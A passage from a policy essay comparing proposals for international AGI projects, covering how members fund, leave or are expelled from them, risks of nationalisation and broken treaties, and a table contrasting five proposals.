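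Knowledge is harder to divide than money when a state leaves a joint project. The state can return chips and give up its licence to a model, but its researchers will remember how the partners trained it. According to Abecassis and colleagues, leading AI laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets because patents would reveal too much. They call for rules on sharing jointly developed secrets but do not discuss what a former member may do with them.

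Leaving is easiest in Bostrom's model, because an investor can sell its shares to another investor and the company keeps the money originally paid for them. A government's exit would therefore not reduce the company's funds, although a large sale could lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise more money. Shares with extra votes might be harder to sell, since Bostrom would let companies restrict them to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.

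A member can also be expelled. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences. Turkish companies made hundreds of the aircraft's parts, so the United States had to find other suppliers. An allied AI project that relied on one country for essential chips or machines would face the same problem if it expelled that country.

Brundage asks how partners could wind down a whole project if it failed. The order of work in that plan partly addresses this. Partners would first develop secure chips and data centres, then focus on safety research, and only later work together to build much more capable models. If they gave up after the first stage, each would still have better security for its own computers. As a fallback for the European plan, Juijn and colleagues propose renting unwanted chips to companies and universities, which would recover more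 money in the second year than in the fourth.

### The risks that remain when the money is private

Private funding removes the need for an annual vote in each partner's legislature. But it leaves the company exposed to decisions by the government of the country where it is based, and could make that government's elections matter more.

Nationalisation is the most dramatic danger. Bostrom thinks a successful AGI company would be a tempting target because it could make enormous profits while people blamed it for their lost jobs. A new government could also impose a special tax or force foreigners to sell their shares. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested an additional 10% tax on incomes or gains above $1 trillion, and thought this would be compatible with the model but rates close to 100% would not. An election could move the tax rate a long way between those figures,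 which would change what the shares are worth.

Bostrom's main argument for private ownership is legal. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the newer law and offer foreign partners no remedy. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can claim it too.

Bostrom's example of a broken agreement between governments also involved a change of leaders. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had promised that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War. In August 1946, after Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost an election, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. Most members of Congress had never been told about the promise. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

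Property rights would have protected an investor better than that promise protected Britain, but compensation can be very slow. The United States seized the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not confirm an award of compensation until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign governments might feel the same about AGI if they wanted to use it rather than profit from it.

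The export order of June 2026 illustrates this problem better than any nationalisation does. It cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Mythos model without taking anyone's shares. A foreign government that had owned a fifth of the company, the most that Bostrom suggests for any one country, would have kept its investment but lost access to the model. Courts rarely treat a rule that merely reduces a company's profits as a seizure of property. Owning shares is therefore a reasonable way for a country to get some of the wealth from AI, but a poor way to secure continued access to the technology.

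Some versions of Bostrom's plan would depend on politicians from the start. If one company led the field, the US government might give it subsidies, exempt it from competition law and hold back its rivals. The next administration could withdraw all of this support. Bostrom wants leaders to renew their promises periodically, but this helps only while they still intend to keep them.

The proposed defences against confiscation resemble those in the Intelsat for AGI. A company could put data centres in several countries, and foreign governments could hold keys that could shut down the American ones. Bostrom also counts on wealthy and influential shareholders to oppose confiscation at home. Shareholder opposition may be the most realistic of the three defences because it requires no treaty or new technology, but it would work less well against a government that had won an election by attacking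 those shareholders.

Private investors can also withdraw funding faster than parliaments. A fall in AI share prices could, within weeks, leave a company unable to raise money, while a legislature usually takes until the next budget to cut funding. A government that relies on private money has to watch the markets as well as its partners' elections.

### The four answers compared

"Silent" in this table means the proposal sets no rule. The last two entries for the allied partnership are precedents from its closest model, the F-35 programme.

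| Proposal | Who pays, and for how long | Who can decide without national capitals | What happens when a government changes | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-power partnership, Abecassis and colleagues | Members, in money, compute, data or staff; silent on duration | Appointed leaders; silent on voting | Silent | Silent |
| CERN for AI, Petropoulos and colleagues | EU, member states and companies; €30–35 billion for three years, then a longer commitment, perhaps seven years | Executive director for daily work; national representatives for major scaling and release decisions | No procedure; other members must approve a state's new representative | Expulsion possible; silent on notice and payment |
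| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Members buy shares in stages; interim terms until five years after AGI or 2045; silent on missed payments | United States alone for most decisions; two-thirds of votes for major ones | Silent; a new US president takes over 52% of the votes | Silent; loss of AI trade for countries that train large models without permission |
| Open global investment, Bostrom | Shareholders, for as long as they are willing to invest | Company directors, within the host country's rules | Host government may change taxes, regulation or access; investors can claim compensation for seizure | Sell the shares |
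| Allied partnership, Belfield | Governments, probably by borrowing, with companies and investors | Joint decisions under US leadership | Canada kept paying while it reconsidered buying the jet | The United States removed Turkey in 2019 |
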